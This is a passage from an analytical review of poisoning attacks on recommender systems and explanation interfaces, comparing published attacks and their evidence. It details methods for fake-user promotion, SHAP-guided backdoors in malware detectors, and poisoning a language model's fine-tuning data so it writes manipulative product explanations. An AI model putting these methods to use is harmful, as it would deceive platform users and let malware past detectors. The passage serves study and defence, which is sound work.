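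Real users' data also counteract the fake users' effect on the target. Suppose a hundred real users have the embedding (0.9, 0.1) and have not watched the target film, while five fake users with the same embedding have. If every record has equal weight and the film's embedding is free to fit this group, its predicted score for them is the average of a hundred zeros and five ones, or about 0.05. If a recorded interaction weighs 20 times as much as an empty cell, the score rises to 0.5. Zhang and colleagues used this weight in their matrix-factorisation models. The same fake users may therefore have very different effects depending on how the real service treats missing data, which the attacker does not know.

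It is less clear which items are easiest to promote. For the least popular fifth of films, RAPU-R achieved a hit ratio of only 0.002 on MovieLens-100K, or about two users, and choosing filler items at random did no worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such films start too far from most users' embeddings. In Huang and colleagues' tests with 5 per cent fake users, DL-Attack had a higher hit ratio for unpopular targets than for random ones on MovieLens-100K, but a lower one on MovieLens-1M and on music data from Last.fm. Unpopular targets still gained more relative to where they started. Huang and colleagues think this is because unpopular items compete with fewer closely related ones.

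The filler items can also compete with the target item, because the fake users' interactions may raise their scores too. Huang and colleagues suggest this as one reason why, on MovieLens-100K, DL-Attack worked best with 20 filler items and did worse with more. H-CARS allows up to 100 on the same data.

H-CARS's objective doesn't make the fake users look ordinary. The limit on history length keeps them from interacting with thousands of items, but a group of accounts that all have exactly 100 films and share the same targets could still stand out, since real users' histories vary widely in length. DL-Attack and Fang and colleagues' attack disguise their fake users a little by drawing ratings for filler items from a normal distribution fitted to real ratings. H-CARS uses records of whether a user interacted with an item, not ratings, so it could disguise fake users only through its choice of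 items, and it chooses those solely for their effect on the target.

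## What the H-CARS experiments show

Chen and colleagues tested whether fake users designed using the surrogate also work against the recommender it imitates. H-CARS beat three other attacks in most of their tests, usually by a small margin. But the published figures leave it unclear how many people saw a target item, and the design of the tests makes it hard to tell whether H-CARS did better because of the explanations.

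### The set-up

Chen and colleagues tested H-CARS on MovieLens-100K, which has 943 users, and on a larger set of Yelp ratings, with 31,668 users and 38,048 businesses. They attacked two recommenders, NCF and RCF, and used ACCENT to explain 60 per cent of the interactions. They sampled five target items and added fake users equal to 0.5, 1, 3 or 5 per cent of the real ones. This came to between 5 and 47 accounts on MovieLens and between 158 and 1,583 on Yelp. They ran each test with 80 per cent of the training data and again with 30 per cent, and compared H-CARS with RAPU-R, DL-Attack and the bandwagon attack.

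In the H-CARS paper, a MovieLens rating counts as an interaction only if it is above 4. Read literally, this keeps only the five-star ratings. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) also kept only five-star ratings in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, which used the larger MovieLens-1M. That left them with 226,310 of about a million ratings, or 38 films per user. A similar share of MovieLens-100K would leave the average user with about 24 films. H-CARS allows each fake user up to 100, so 47 fake users could contribute as many interactions as nearly 200 real ones. Xie and colleagues instead limited each fake user to the real users' average.

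### The results

The table gives the scores with 5 per cent fake users, in the unit of the published table, HR@10 × 100.

| Dataset and recommender | Training data | H-CARS | RAPU-R | DL-Attack | Bandwagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, NCF | 80% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| MovieLens, RCF | 80% | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Yelp, NCF | 80% | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Yelp, RCF | 80% | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
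| MovieLens, NCF | 30% | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| MovieLens, RCF | 30% | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Yelp, NCF | 30% | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Yelp, RCF | 30% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

There are 32 settings, counting those with fewer fake users. H-CARS scored highest in 27 and tied for highest in two. In the other three, all with the fewest fake users and 80 per cent of the data, it trailed DL-Attack by 0.01.

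The three optimised attacks have scores much closer to one another than to that of the bandwagon attack. On MovieLens with NCF and 80 per cent of the data, they score between 0.82 and 0.91, while the bandwagon attack scores 0.26. An attacker who switched from the bandwagon attack to RAPU-R would get most of the benefit of H-CARS.

Chen and colleagues add that H-CARS's lead over RAPU-R grows with the number of fake users. The lead widens in most rows of their table, but on MovieLens with NCF and 80 per cent of the data it is 0.05 with both the fewest and the most fake users. Because all the scores rise, the relative lead there falls from 16 to 6 per cent.

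### How many people saw a target item

If HR@10 × 100 is 0.91, then 0.91 per cent of real users had a target item in their top ten. On MovieLens that is about nine users, and the lead over RAPU-R is equivalent to about half a user. On Yelp the lead is 0.02, or about six users.

It is very unlikely that the caption is wrong and 0.91 is a plain fraction, meaning that 91 per cent of users saw a target item. In RAPU-R's original tests, with NCF and 5 per cent fake users on the same film data, it put at least one of five targets in the top 50 of 19.5 per cent of users. It could hardly reach 86 per cent with lists of ten, as that reading would require.

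The percentages in Chen and colleagues' text do not settle the matter. They report that H-CARS beats RAPU-R by 5 per cent and DL-Attack by 8 per cent on MovieLens. With NCF and 5 per cent fake users, the table has gaps of 0.05 and 0.09, or relative leads of 6 and 11 per cent, so neither the gaps nor the relative leads match exactly. They also report a lead of 0.6 per cent over RAPU-R with 30 per cent of the MovieLens data, where the gap in the table is 0.06. These figures match only if each entry must be multiplied by ten to give a percentage, in which case H-CARS reached 9.1 per cent of users, or about 86 people. They also report leads of 0.1 and 0.6 per cent on "the H-CARS dataset", which does not exist, and no row of the table has gaps of 0.01 and 0.06. The version published at the SIGIR conference has the same caption, table and percentages as the preprint.

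Huang and colleagues provide an outside check, because they tested DL-Attack on the same film data with a form of NCF. With 0.5 per cent fake users and random targets, they measured a hit ratio of 0.0034, or 0.34 per cent. The H-CARS table gives 0.34 for the same setting. With 5 per cent fake users, they measured 1.51 per cent, against 0.82 in the table. These figures are similar enough to support the caption.

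However, the two papers may not measure the same thing. Huang and colleagues calculated the share of users who received one particular target, then averaged over targets. Chen and colleagues define the hit ratio this way when they describe the attack, but when they report the experiments, they count a user as a hit if at least one of the five targets is on the list, which should give a higher figure. Lists of ten films drawn at random would include at least one of five targets for about 2.9 per cent of users, or 28 people on MovieLens. In Huang and colleagues' tests, random targets had an average hit ratio of 0.25 per cent with no attack, so five of them could together reach up to 1.25 per cent, or about twelve people. By that second measure, it would be odd if H-CARS, with 47 fake users, reached only nine.

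Xie and colleagues' figures support the same conclusion. These researchers also count users who receive at least one of five random targets, though in lists of 20. On MovieLens-1M with no attack, between 1.5 and 6.1 per cent of users received at least one, depending on the recommender.

Two readings of the table remain plausible. It may give percentages averaged over single targets, in which case the caption is right and the description of the measure is wrong. Or it may count users who received any of the five targets, in which case each entry represents ten times as many people as the caption implies. RAPU-R would then have reached 8.6 per cent of users with lists of ten, which is believable beside its 19.5 per cent with lists of 50. Per target, the two readings differ only by a factor of about two. If 9.1 per cent of users received at least one of the five targets and few received more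 than one, each target reached about 1.8 per cent of users, compared with 0.91 per cent under the first reading.

The attacks rank in the same order whatever the scale, but their practical effect depends on it. Chen and colleagues do not report a hit ratio measured before adding any fake users, which would have resolved much of this uncertainty. Without it, one cannot calculate how much any of the attacks raised the targets. The bandwagon attack's lowest score on MovieLens with NCF and 80 per cent of the data is 0.09, well below the 0.25 per cent that Huang and colleagues found with no attack at all. The five targets may have been unusually obscure films, or the recommender trained on five-star ratings may have concentrated on fewer titles.

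### How reliable the lead is

Chen and colleagues give no error bars and do not say how many times they ran each test. If the caption is right, one MovieLens user accounts for 0.106, so an entry of 0.02 must be an average over multiple targets or runs.

Averaging is important with numbers this small. If a target is expected to reach nine users, each independently, chance alone would typically move the count by about three between runs. Retraining a neural recommender from a different random start adds more variation. Huang and colleagues therefore trained and tested the recommender 30 times, and used ten targets of each kind in most of their tests. Xie and colleagues averaged ten runs with newly drawn targets and published the standard deviations.

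H-CARS came first in 27 of the 32 settings, which is evidence that it was somewhat better. If the attacks were equally good and the settings independent, this would almost never happen. The settings are not independent, though. If Chen and colleagues used the same five films throughout, a surrogate that happened to place those films well would put H-CARS first in every MovieLens row. They also gave the counterfactual loss a different weight on each dataset, which suggests that they tuned H-CARS for each, but they do not mention tuning the other attacks.

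None of the tests included a recommender that screens out suspicious accounts. This may favour H-CARS, which does little to disguise its fake users.

The H-CARS paper gives no link to code, and anyone replicating the experiments would have to choose a scale, correct the printed loss functions and supply the missing search procedure. Wang and colleagues' survey came with ARLib, an open-source library of poisoning attacks and datasets that lets researchers compare attacks under the same conditions. The most useful additions to the H-CARS results table would be a row with no attack and a row with the counterfactual loss switched off.

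### Whether the explanations made the difference

Chen and colleagues gave the explanation data to all the attacks in the table, not just H-CARS. The rivals used it as negative samples, which are user-item pairs that training treats as non-interactions. The table therefore compares different ways of using explanations, combined with different surrogates and different ways of designing fake users. The separate test of the surrogate, described earlier, isolates the counterfactual loss but does not measure hits.

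Negative samples could even have harmed the rival attacks. Suppose the recommender shows X to a user because she watched A and B. The explanation describes a hypothetical user with the same history without A and B. NCR can represent this hypothetical user, but matrix factorisation cannot, because it has only one embedding for the real user. If the attacker enters the real user and X as a negative sample, he trains the surrogate to give X a low score where the real recommender gives it a high one. He could avoid this by adding an artificial user with the shorter history. Chen and colleagues do not say which they did. They also do not explain how the bandwagon attack used negative samples, given that it trains no model.

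The strongest evidence that explanations help the attack comes from tests with scarce data. On MovieLens with NCF and 5 per cent fake users, H-CARS leads RAPU-R by about 6 per cent with 80 per cent of the data and by about 21 per cent with 30 per cent. In the other three combinations of dataset and recommender, the same reduction in data increases its lead over the best rival from 3–5 per cent to 18–33 per cent. Some of this increase is arithmetic, because a fixed gap is a larger share of a smaller score. But the average gap over all settings also grew, from 0.017 to 0.028, while the scores themselves fell by more than half. One would expect this if explanations replaced some of the missing interactions.

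Another possible reason is that NCR may learn better from few interactions than the rivals' surrogates do, with or without explanations. H-CARS coped with scarce data better than the other optimised attacks, but the bandwagon attack, which hardly uses the data, coped better still. On MovieLens with NCF, H-CARS and the bandwagon attack both kept 38 per cent of their scores when the data shrank. In the other three combinations, the bandwagon attack kept between 38 and 57 per cent, while H-CARS kept between 21 and 34.

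It is also unclear whether the 30 per cent limit applied only to the attacker's data or also to the recommender's. Chen and colleagues assume that an attacker sees only part of the interaction matrix, so 30 per cent is probably the share the attacker could see. In that case, the scores fell much more steeply than in Huang and colleagues' test on MovieLens-1M, where an attacker with 30 per cent of the ratings did almost as well as one with all of them. Sample size could explain the difference. Thirty per cent of MovieLens-1M is about 300,000 ratings, whereas 30 per cent of the five-star ratings in MovieLens-100K would be about seven films per user. If the recommender also trained on less data, however, the test changed both the system under attack and the attacker's knowledge.

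If explanations produced H-CARS's lead, more accurate ones might be expected to produce a larger lead. In Tran and colleagues' tests, ACCENT's explanations were correct much more often for RCF than for NCF. Yet with 5 per cent fake users on MovieLens, H-CARS led the best rival by 4 per cent on RCF and 6 per cent on NCF with most of the data, and by 18 and 21 per cent with little of it. The table shows no sign that better explanations helped, but RCF may be harder to copy for reasons unrelated to explanations, since it also uses data on relations between items, which the surrogate lacks.

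Chen and colleagues kept the share of explained interactions at 60 per cent throughout. On MovieLens with 80 per cent of the data, that could mean about 11,000 explanations, more than eleven for every user. The experiments do not show whether 500 would be enough, which would matter to an attacker who had to collect them a few at a time.

### What attackers achieve without explanations

Work from 2025 and 2026 gives some idea of how much an attacker needs explanations, because it improves on earlier attacks by other means. Xie and colleagues start from the problem that fake users designed on one model often work less well on another. Their method, SharpAP, does not try to make the surrogate a better copy. It designs fake users that would still work if the surrogate were slightly wrong:

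$$\min_{Y'} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; L_{atk}(\theta^* + \delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L(Y, Y'; \theta)$$

L_atk is low when the surrogate gives the target items high scores for real users. After training the surrogate on the real and fake data, SharpAP searches for the change δ in the surrogate's parameters, of size at most ε, that would damage the attack most. It then adjusts the fake histories Y′ to keep L_atk low even with that change. This extra step needs only one more gradient calculation per round, and an attacker can add it to existing methods.

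Xie and colleagues justify this by assuming that the real recommender's embeddings lie within a distance ε of the surrogate's. That is doubtful, since two models can make the same predictions with very different embeddings. Their experiments are more persuasive. They added SharpAP to RAPU, the method from the paper that introduced RAPU-R, and tested it on MovieLens-1M with 1 per cent fake users. They designed the fake users on a matrix-factorisation surrogate. Against LightGCN, which builds its embeddings from the network of users and items, the hit ratio for lists of 20 was 4.2 per cent with no attack, 5.0 per cent with RAPU alone and 6.2 per cent with RAPU and SharpAP together. The best combination of methods reached 6.6 per cent.

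Across five recommenders, adding SharpAP raised RAPU's hit ratio by 6 to 37 per cent. With the same 1 per cent of fake users, H-CARS beat RAPU-R by 4 to 11 per cent with 80 per cent of the data, and by 11 to 60 per cent with 30 per cent (the 60 per cent is 0.08 against 0.05). The comparison is rough, because Xie and colleagues' attacker sees all the real interactions. But for an attacker with plenty of data, SharpAP's small change to the optimisation seems to help at least as much as H-CARS's combination of explanations and a new surrogate.

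*IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to reduce the number of fake accounts an attack needs. On a platform with a million users, 1 per cent means 10,000 fake accounts, so the paper tests attacks with 0.05 or 0.1 per cent. The attacker has part of the platform's data and wants to promote a target item to a chosen group of users. He first looks for a trigger item that is easier to promote to the group than the target. He runs one round of optimisation for each candidate on his surrogate model and picks the item whose attack loss falls most. His fake users then interact with both the trigger and the target, and he optimises the rest of their histories to promote the two together. Raising the trigger in the group's recommendations then raises the target too.

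On Amazon book data, ten fake accounts raised the share of the group with the target book in their top 20 from zero to 1.14 per cent. An earlier attack with the same number of accounts had no effect. The published percentages fit a group of 1,050 people, twelve of whom were recommended the book. These people had similar tastes, and in a randomly chosen group the share was only 0.40 per cent.

The MovieLens-1M results are less clear. Three fake accounts raised the hit ratio from 5.36 to 6.51 per cent, and a single account raised it from 5.82 to 6.20 per cent. Both starting figures are for the same recommender with no attack, but they differ by 0.46 points, more than the single account's apparent gain. Mao and colleagues caution that results on public datasets are not direct evidence about large commercial platforms. The smallest H-CARS test used 0.5 per cent fake users, ten times the lowest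 share here, so it is unknown whether explanations would help an attacker with a handful of accounts.

The most direct alternative to using explanations is to copy a recommender from its top-k lists alone. *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies such attacks on sequential recommenders, which predict a user's next item from their recent items in order. The attacker submits a made-up history of one item, adds an item from the returned list to the history, and repeats the process. He then trains a surrogate to reproduce the lists, with more weight on items near the top.

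On MovieLens-1M, between 63 and 76 per cent of the items in the surrogate's top ten were also in the original's, depending on the type of recommender. On sparse data about beauty products, agreement was only 36 to 47 per cent. Their attack succeeded 93 to 98 per cent of the time in some black-box tests, but these rates are not comparable with H-CARS's hit ratios. Their attacker adds items to the histories of existing users, which is impossible under H-CARS's assumptions.

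A recommender that accepts made-up histories also lets an attacker produce his own counterfactual explanations. He can submit a history of forty films, then resubmit it forty times, leaving out a different film each time, and see when the recommendation changes. These results come directly from the model, so they avoid ACCENT's estimation errors, but they show the effect of deleting an input, not of retraining without it. With an explanation interface, he would need fewer queries but learn little that he could not find out this way. The interface is more useful against a recommender like NCF, which does not accept made-up histories, and for an attacker who can see few of the real interactions.

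## Other attacks that combine poisoning and explanations

Three years before H-CARS, researchers designed an attack on malware detectors in which the attacker computes the explanations himself. As in H-CARS, the explanations help him choose the poisoned data. In other attacks, the attacker wants to change the explanations. He may poison a bank's training data so that rejected applicants receive advice that is harder to follow, or poison the language model that writes a shop's explanations so that the explanations persuade customers to buy his product.

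### Explanations that guide the poisoning

Security companies train malware detectors partly on files that anyone can submit to shared databases. Antivirus programs label these files as malicious or benign, so an attacker can contribute files but cannot choose their labels. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) showed how an attacker could still plant a backdoor, a pattern that makes the trained detector accept files it should reject. The attacker adds the pattern to harmless files and submits them. The antivirus programs correctly label these files benign, and a detector trained on them learns to associate the pattern with benign files. When the attacker later adds the pattern to malware, the detector lets it through.

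A detector of this type reduces each file to a list of features, such as its size. The attacker has to decide which features to use in the pattern and what values to give them. Severi and colleagues chose them with SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method that divides a model's prediction among the features:

$$s(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_j(x)$$

Here s(x) is the detector's raw score for file x, φ₀ is a constant and φⱼ(x) is the contribution of feature j. Positive contributions push the score towards "malicious" and negative ones towards "benign".

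One version of the attack picks the features whose contributions, ignoring their signs, have the largest total over all files. For each of these features, it then picks the value v that minimises

$$\frac{1}{c_v} + \sum_{x \in X_v} |\phi(x)|$$

where X_v is the set of files with that value, c_v is the number of such files and φ(x) is the feature's contribution in file x. The first term favours common values, which look ordinary. The second favours values that have had little influence on the detector, because the poison then has little existing evidence to overcome. If each file with the value adds m to the sum on average, the score is 1/c + cm, which is lowest when c = 1/√m. For m = 0.0001, the best value would be one that appears in 100 files.

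A stealthier version copies a combination of values that already occurs in benign files. It picks the feature and value that most strongly indicate a benign file, discards every file without that value, and repeats this on the rest. Hundreds or thousands of real files may then match the whole pattern, whereas the first version's pattern stops matching any real file after three or four features.

Severi and colleagues tested the attack on a collection of Windows programs with 600,000 training files and 2,351 features. They poisoned 1 per cent of the files (6,000) with a pattern of eight features. LightGBM, a detector that combines many decision trees, then recognised less than 3 per cent of the marked malware, all of which it had recognised before the attack. When they poisoned 0.25 per cent of the files, it still missed more than half. Its accuracy on unmarked files changed by less than 0.1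 per cent on average, so ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal the backdoor. Small patterns were less effective against a neural network, but a pattern of 32 features reduced its detection rate to about 5 per cent.

Real files are harder to edit than lists of numbers. Many of the 2,351 features come from hash functions, which are difficult to reverse, and changing some features also changes others. Severi and colleagues built a tool that could set 17 features in almost any Windows program. In tests, the benign files it marked always kept their benign label, and 61 to 66 per cent of the malware it marked still worked as malware. The table shows how much these limits and limits on the attacker's knowledge weakened the attack on LightGBM.

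| Source of the SHAP values | Features the attacker can change | Poisoned share of training files | Marked malware still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector itself | Any (8 used) | 1% | Under 3% |
| A surrogate neural network | Any (16 used) | 1% | About 18% |
| Queries to the detector | 17 | 1% | 45% |
| A surrogate neural network | 17 | Not stated | 55% |
| A surrogate trained on 20% of the data | 17 | 1% | About 89% |
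| A surrogate trained on 20% of the data | 17 | 4% | About 60% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the method of choosing the pattern also varies. The last two, for example, use the stealthier version, which was generally weaker against LightGBM. The attack worked in every case, and it also worked on other types of file. With 1.5 per cent poison, a PDF malware detector recognised 21 per cent of the marked malicious PDFs. With 2 per cent, an Android malware detector recognised 43 per cent of the marked malicious apps.

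It is less clear how much of this success is due to the explanations, because the main experiments compare SHAP-chosen patterns with one another, not with patterns chosen at random or by a simpler rule. The H-CARS experiments have a similar gap.

Kuppa and Le-Khac's attack in *Adversarial XAI Methods in Cybersecurity* (2021) is closer to H-CARS because it uses counterfactual explanations. According to *SoK* (2022), a review of explainable machine learning in computer security, they used the explanations to find the features of malware that most affect a classifier's decision, then designed training samples around those features to poison the classifier. They also trained a surrogate on a model's predictions and explanations, as H-CARS does, but the review lists this as a separate attack meant to copy the model. Poisoning with counterfactual explanations is therefore older than H-CARS, so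 H-CARS's claim to be the first attack of its type can be true only for recommenders.

H-CARS and the SHAP attack also differ in who computes the explanations. In H-CARS, the operator computes them on the real recommender, and the attacker needs them to build his surrogate. The SHAP attacker computes them himself, either on the real detector or on a surrogate he has already trained on other data. Closing the explanation interface would therefore cut off the H-CARS attacker's explanations but not affect the SHAP attacker. The SHAP attacker does need to know which features the detector uses, which Severi and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

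A backdoor is also easier to achieve than promotion. The malware author controls the poisoned files and the file he later wants the detector to accept, so he can put the pattern in both. An attacker who promotes a film has to change the recommendations of people whose histories he cannot edit. This helps explain why 1 per cent poison could hide over 97 per cent of marked malware, while H-CARS, with 5 per cent fake users, reached at most about 9 per cent of real users.

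### Explanations as the target

Because people act on explanations, an attacker has a reason to corrupt them even if the predictions stay the same. *Explainable but Vulnerable* (2025) points out that a security analyst may need a reliable explanation before taking down something an AI system has flagged as malicious. A rejected loan applicant may spend months trying to meet the conditions in a counterfactual explanation. Artelt and colleagues studied how poisoned data could make those conditions harder to meet, which they call increasing the cost of recourse.

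Let D be the original training data and P the attacker's additions. The attack succeeds if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \varphi}\left[\theta\left(CF(x, h_{D \cup P})\right)\right] > \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \varphi}\left[\theta\left(CF(x, h_{D})\right)\right]$$

The subscript on the classifier h denotes its training data. CF(x, h) is the change that the explanation recommends to person x, and θ measures the cost of that change. The distribution φ specifies whom the attacker wants to harm, whether one person (a local attack), a group, or everyone the model rejects (a global attack).

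Suppose a bank's classifier gives each applicant the same result as the past applicant with the most similar income. The nearest cases on either side of the threshold are a rejection at 20,000 and an approval at 60,000, so the threshold is halfway between them, at 40,000. The advice to the person who earns 20,000 is to earn 20,000 more. The attacker then adds a made-up applicant who earned 40,000 and was rejected. The threshold moves to 50,000, halfway between the new rejection and the old approval, and the advice becomes to earn 30,000 more. Artelt and colleagues proved that adding a point of this kind always increases the recommended change for a nearest-neighbour classifier. They similarly proved the global effect for a simple linear classifier.

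For other classifiers, their method finds rejected people close to the threshold and computes counterfactual explanations for them. It then applies the recommended changes until each person's data reaches the threshold or slightly passes it. The attacker adds the resulting points to the training data, labelled as rejections. This requires only the model's predictions and a program that generates counterfactual explanations. The explanations here are both a guide for the poisoning and its target.

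Artelt and colleagues tested this on data about loans, diabetes and crime rates, with three types of classifier and four ways of generating explanations. They used DiCE, one of the four, to create the poison for all the tests. In the table, a positive figure in the global columns means that poisoning made the changes suggested by the explanations larger. A positive figure in the group columns means that it widened the gap between the changes suggested to two groups, such as men and women. Each range covers nine combinations of data and classifier.

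| Type of explanation | Poison, global | Change in cost | Poison, group | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest training example with the desired result | 10% | 0.64 to 9.81 | 10% | 0.13 to 9.06 |
| DiCE (several different small changes) | 10% | 0.66 to 9.45 | 40% | 0.08 to 10.09 |
| Guided by typical examples | 20% | 0.38 to 14.22 | 50% | 0.07 to 12.40 |
| FACE (a path through realistic examples) | 40% | −0.91 to 15.24 | 40% | −0.20 to 14.32 |

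The cost rose in 33 of the 36 global tests and the gap widened in 35 of the 36 group tests, though by less than 0.15 in six of those 35. The cost sums the changes to all features, so the high figures for the crime data, which have 100 features, do not necessarily mean that the attack worked better there. The gap has no sign, so a wider gap does not show which group was worse off. Artelt and colleagues tested the local attack only for a neural network on the diabetes data, and they report that the cost rose there too.

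The attacks use a lot of poison. Ten per cent of the loan data is about 80 made-up applicants for 800 real ones, and the attacks on FACE needed four times as many. This much poison also made the classifiers less accurate, especially in the global attacks, and the drop in accuracy could alert the operator. Artelt and colleagues suggest that FACE and the method guided by typical examples may resist poisoning better because they look for plausible explanations. They add that earlier attacks on other kinds of explanation assumed that the attacker could alter existing training records, possibly all of them, which is a stronger assumption than adding new ones.

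A similar effect could occur in a recommender without anyone intending it. In the earlier ACCENT example, X led Y by 0.18, and items A, B and C had influences of 0.12, 0.09 and 0.02 on the gap. Suppose fake users promote X and widen the gap to 0.22, while the influences stay the same. Removing A and B would then no longer be enough, and the explanation would grow to {A, B, C}. If the gap exceeded 0.23, ACCENT could not explain X by comparing it with Y. A user who wanted to stop seeing a promoted item would have to delete more of her history, or would get no explanation.

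### How easily a recommender's explanations change

In *Stability of Explainable Recommendation*, Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra (2023) changed the parameters of trained recommenders and found that the explanations often deteriorated much faster than the recommendations. Changing parameters directly is not data poisoning, and an attacker with that much control could promote an item without registering fake users. But the experiments are relevant because fake users also work by changing a model's parameters.

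The three recommenders that Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra tested explain a recommendation by naming features of the item, such as a phone's battery or screen. One of them, CER (Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation), looks for the smallest change to an item's features that would remove it from the user's list. Its explanations are counterfactual, but they concern the item and not the user's history. Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra compared the features in each explanation with those the user had praised in a review of the same item. They combined precision and recall into an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no match.

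They added either random noise or adversarial noise, which they designed to do as much damage as possible:

$$\Delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\Delta\| \le \epsilon} L(D;\, \hat{\theta} + \Delta)$$

L is the recommender's loss on data D, θ̂ stands for its trained parameters, and ε limits the size of the change Δ. SharpAP uses a similar worst-case search.

Random noise never changed CER's F1 score by more than 3 per cent. On Amazon electronics data, the smallest amount of adversarial noise cut the score by 58 per cent, from 0.059 to 0.025, but reduced the quality of the recommendations by less than 5 per cent. On Yelp, the largest amount of adversarial noise barely changed the quality of a second recommender, A2CF, but cut its F1 score by 27 per cent. The third, EFM, was more fragile, and even random noise cut its F1 score by 68 per cent on the electronics data.

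An operator who monitors only recommendation quality could therefore miss serious damage to the explanations. However, an F1 score of 0.059 is low to begin with, partly because users mention only some of the features they care about, so the scores may not reflect how useful the explanations are. The results for CER also suggest that the direction of a change matters more than its size. A poisoner has less control over that direction than someone who edits the parameters.

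### Explanations that persuade

A recommender that uses a language model to write its explanations gives an attacker another opportunity. He can leave the recommendations as they are and make the explanation of his product more persuasive. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Biased Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models in Explainable Recommender Systems*, tested this on systems that use two separate models:

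$$v = f(s_u;\, \theta_1), \qquad E_v = g(v;\, \theta_2)$$

The first model takes user u's past purchases s_u, in order, and predicts the next item v. The second takes v and writes the explanation E_v. The attacker poisons only the data used to fine-tune the second model, so the first model's parameters θ₁ stay the same. The attacker's product therefore appears on no more lists, and the hit ratio would not change.

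The target products were shampoo, dolls and bikes, which made up between 0.9 and 2.3 per cent of three Amazon datasets. Chen, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write explanations for them that used product details and three techniques from persuasion psychology: scarcity, expert authority and the product's popularity with similar people. They mixed these with ordinary explanations for other products and fine-tuned four open language models, each with about seven billion parameters, on the result. To check that the models had learned the association, they also ran a test in which every training explanation of a target product contained a marker. The trained models included the marker in more than 90 per cent of their explanations for those products.

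GPT-3.5-turbo then judged the explanations and preferred the poisoned model's explanation of a target product to the clean model's in at least 94 per cent of comparisons. For other products, the two models' explanations were about equally persuasive. When GPT-3.5-turbo ranked the explanations of ten products, the target's mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.22–0.32 to 0.82–0.92. This is the average of 1 divided by the rank, so first place counts as 1 and second place as 0.5. A random order of ten products would give about 0.29, so the clean models' explanations gave the target no particular advantage.

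Chen, Ma and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo to simulate users. They gave it a real customer's purchase history without the last item, along with the poisoned model's explanations of that item and the target, and had it choose between the two. It chose the target in 20 to 50 per cent of cases, depending on the model and dataset. They count each of these cases as a user who gave up the intended purchase.

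The paper does not report how often the simulated customers would have chosen the target after reading a clean model's explanations. Some probably would have, since a purchase history does not determine the next purchase. The effect of the poisoning is only the difference between the rates for the poisoned and clean models. GPT-3.5-turbo is also an imperfect substitute for real customers. When rating explanations on a three-point scale, it agreed with ten human volunteers better than five other language models did, but its average recall over the three ratings was only 50 per cent, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing. It may also be unusually receptive to text by GPT-4, a related model. The experiments show that poisoned data can make a model write explanations that persuade another model, but they do not establish how many people would change their minds.

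The attacker in these experiments also has a lot of control, because he supplies the explanations of the target product in the fine-tuning data. Chen, Ma and colleagues suggest that an attacker could do this by writing fake reviews, but on a real platform these would compete with genuine reviews of the same product. The attack might be easier for products with few reviews. In a test on such products, the marker carried over to some of the new explanations if the product had appeared at least twice in the data, but generally not if it had appeared only once.

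As a defence, Chen, Ma and colleagues reword each request before it reaches the explanation model, because small changes in wording can produce very different answers. They train the rewording model π_B to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(y) + \beta\, D_{KL}\left(\pi_B(\cdot \mid I)\,\|\,\pi_A(\cdot \mid I)\right)\right]$$

I is the original request, y is the resulting explanation and R(y) is its persuasiveness score. The second term penalises rewordings that differ too much from those of a reference model π_A, so that the request keeps its meaning. The weight β sets the balance between the two goals.

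Rewording reduced the number of simulated customers who chose the target by 33 to 68 per cent. These must be relative reductions, because at most about half of the customers had chosen the target originally. If exactly half had, between 16 and 33 per cent of all customers would still choose it. Telling the model to avoid biased explanations reduced the number by 0 to 10 per cent, and also telling it to think step by step raised the reduction to between 13 and 34 per cent.

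The defence does not require the operator to clean the training data or retrain the explanation model. But because it treats persuasiveness itself as the problem, the rewording model might also make honest explanations less persuasive. Chen, Ma and colleagues also trained and tested the defence on requests that involve the target products, but an operator would not normally know which products an attacker had chosen.

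### Learning from the reasons a language model gives

According to Wang and colleagues' 2026 review of recommenders built on language models, researchers have mainly tried to defend against two kinds of attack: data poisoning through fake accounts, and textual attacks, which subtly alter an item's title or description. Textual attacks are particularly effective against recommenders that read item text, and an attacker who sells the item can often edit its description. Neither kind, as the review defines them, requires the attacker to read an explanation.

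An attack like H-CARS on these systems would have to use the reasons they give for their recommendations. A seller might notice that a shop often recommends a rival's shampoo "because you prefer products for sensitive skin", and then add "for sensitive skin" to the description of his own shampoo. Editing the description would be a textual attack, but he would have taken the wording from the explanations.

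How well this worked would depend on whether the stated reasons were the real ones. In the two-model systems that Chen, Ma and colleagues describe, the explanation model receives the recommended item but not the calculation that selected it. A surrogate trained on its explanations would copy the explanation model and learn little about the recommender. If a single language model both chooses the item and explains the choice, the explanation could contain more information, but a plausible reason may still not have influenced the choice. An ACCENT explanation, right or wrong, gives H-CARS a definite claim to train on, whereas a sentence about sensitive skin does not indicate what the shop would have recommended to a customer without that preference.

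## Defences

To promote an item with H-CARS, an attacker has to obtain explanations, train a good enough surrogate on them, register fake users that the operator doesn't notice, and wait for the recommender to retrain on their activity. The operator can interfere at each step. Chen and colleagues propose no defence and only call for research on one. Existing defences come from work on classifiers or ordinary poisoning, and their designers did not test them against H-CARS.

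Protecting the explanations can at best remove the advantage they give an attacker, who can still do damage without them. The RAPU-R attack more than doubled its targets' hit ratio on NCF using interaction data alone. Defences that act on the training data or the training process are harder to build but apply to every poisoning attack.

### Who can ask for an explanation, and how often

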